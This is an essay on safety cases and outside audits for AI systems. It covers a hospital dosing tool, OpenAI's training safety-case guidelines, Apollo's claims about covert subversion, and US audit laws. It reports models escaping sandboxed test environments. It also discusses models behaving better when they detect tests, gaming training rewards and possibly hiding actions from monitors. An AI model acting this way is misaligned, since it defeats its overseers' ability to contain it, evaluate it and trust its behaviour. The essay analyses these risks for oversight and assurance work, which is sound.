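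General-purpose systems are also harder to test. A pedestrian detector gives the same output for the same image on a test track and on a street, but a language model may detect clues that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests, 2,700 of which contain such clues. If it behaves better when the clues are present, only the other 300 tests are good evidence about ordinary use, and the testers may not know which 300 they are.

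### A narrow medical use

Suppose a children's hospital uses a general-purpose model only to read doctors' notes and draft prescriptions for paracetamol. The model may output only a dose in milligrams and the number of hours between doses, and an ordinary program rejects anything else. This gives the model an operating domain. The notes can still contain almost anything, but the worst error the model can make is a wrong number.

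The hospital allows at most 15 milligrams per kilogram in each dose, with at least six hours between doses. The program enforces both limits. For a 20-kilogram child, the largest dose is 300 milligrams, so the program rejects a draft of 3,000 milligrams.

Someone might weigh the child in pounds and write "44" in the note. A program that relies on the model's reading of the note would then treat the child as weighing 44 kilograms, calculate a limit of 660 milligrams and accept a draft of 600, which is twice the safe dose. The rule about following distance failed in the same way when perception overestimated the gap. The hospital can avoid relying on the note by sending the weight to the program directly from the ward's scales. But the program would still accept 300 milligrams for a child whose liver disease makes paracetamol dangerous, unless someone had written a rule about that and the diagnosis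 was on record.

The hospital can also count the system's errors and compare them with doctors' errors. Before a nurse gives the drug, a pharmacist checks every draft, mixed in with prescriptions written by doctors, without knowing which are which. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the pharmacist must check about 3,000 drafts and find no such errors. At 30 drafts a day, that takes 100 days. The pharmacist will miss some errors, so the hospital should occasionally have a second pharmacist repeat the checks.

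The hospital also needs a contract that keeps the model version fixed during those 100 days. Even then, the results apply only to this use. A parent who asks the same model for a dose at home has no pharmacist and no scales connected to a checking program. The hospital can make a good safety argument because it uses very little of what the model can do, and a developer who sells the model for every purpose can't make the same argument.

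### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers have begun to write safety cases for an earlier stage, model training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

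卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation must cover:

| Part of the safety case | What OpenAI wants developers to do |
|---|---|
| Alignment, or training the model to act as its developers intend | Find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Containment | Strengthen the sandbox (the closed-off computing environment where the model works), attack it repeatedly to find gaps, and store records of what the model did so that nobody can alter them |
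| Monitoring | Watch for known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause the run automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time |

A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the developer must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

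The dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of looking for defeaters, which the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case had little reason to do. An outsider can also easily check the automatic pause by triggering an alert, leaving it unanswered and seeing whether training stops. But most of the other items are methods and safeguards that, like the methods in ISO 26262, could all be in place without anyone knowing how often the system fails.

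The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version "a good aspirational list" but doubts that following all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that it relies on listing risks one by one, which is the familiar open-context problem. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would help with measurement, because attempts, like near misses on the road, should be more common than completed harms.

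OpenAI had a practical reason to start with training, where it controls the computers and can decide what the model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. A training run therefore has a much clearer operating domain than a public chatbot. But during tests in 2026, models reached outside systems from environments that were supposed to contain them, which is evidence that a documented test set-up can differ from the actual one.

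OpenAI now combines sandboxing with monitoring, alignment training and other controls. The combination should help, but a model capable enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions from the monitor, so the two safeguards could fail together.

A safety case for training doesn't show that the hospital's dosing tool is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. Even a review before public release can't cover every hospital's notes, scales and checking program.

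On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would need stronger safeguards for more capable models, much as carmakers need stricter methods for more dangerous functions. Perplexity is easy to measure, but someone would still have to show that it tracks how dangerous a model is or how hard it is to monitor.

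### What a safety case for advanced AI would have to claim

Researchers were proposing safety cases for frontier AI well before OpenAI's guidelines. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues suggested that both companies and governments could use safety cases, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published sketches of possible arguments. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was "probably infeasible" but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

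Such a limit would make the top claim much more precise than "we have strong safeguards", but it would be very hard to support because there is no long record of similar systems to calculate it from. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate over frontier safety cases as "nascent" and propose to rethink its foundations.

An assessment planned at OpenAI gives a better idea of what the argument might look like. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists its four claims:

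1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. The model has not attempted subversion while staff used it.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, people could detect this.

These claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third, because staff might not have noticed an attempt. The second is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested. An assessor who found support for each claim would still have to check whether one hidden ability could undermine several of them.

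Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on conventional guards, such as the hospital's dosing program, but Apollo's claims are mostly about the AI itself. Developers of a model that does many kinds of work may have no simple guard that can recognise every dangerous action, so they have to make claims about the model itself, which are harder to support.

### Audits and outside assessors

Governments and companies are also turning to outside checks, which differ in whether they cover the developer's process, its safety argument or the system:

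| Arrangement | What the outsider mainly examines |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Process: compliance with the law and internal controls |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Models and developers, by standards that approved private bodies set |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | It regulates the auditors and leaves the subject of the audit open |
| White House accord | Process: internal safety controls |
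| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | The system, with part of the argument |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to decide when a model has dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any deviations, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

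Because the developer chooses the thresholds, it could pass the audit by following a weak framework perfectly. The auditor could probably finish the work without running any tests on a model. The developer also hires the auditor, much as the Gujarati factories did before the experiment that assigned auditors at random. But the law makes it harder to publish a good procedure and then ignore it. Levi and colleagues report penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

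The California bills dealt with who should check AI models. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can help a developer find a qualified auditor, or help the public identify a bad one, but it doesn't give the auditor access to a model.

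The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new outside assessments support the commitments it made under the accord.

Those assessments, announced on 16 November, examine the system in more depth than the Illinois audit must. Besides Apollo, OpenAI chose METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. Its work comes closest to a review of the safety case's argument, because it will have access to some of the safety-case documents.

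The assessors' access is limited. Apollo's team of six has four months, and it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

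thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The Illinois audit should cover some of that from 2028, so the two kinds of check would complement each other. Until then, the assessors might find a dangerous behaviour in one training run without learning whether the company ignored its rules in another.

Even with full access, auditors may have more material than they can review themselves. In an earlier investigation at OpenAI, three outside researchers had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An audit that depends on such agents needs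 evidence that they notice what matters. Auditors could, for example, plant known problems in the records and count how many the agents find.
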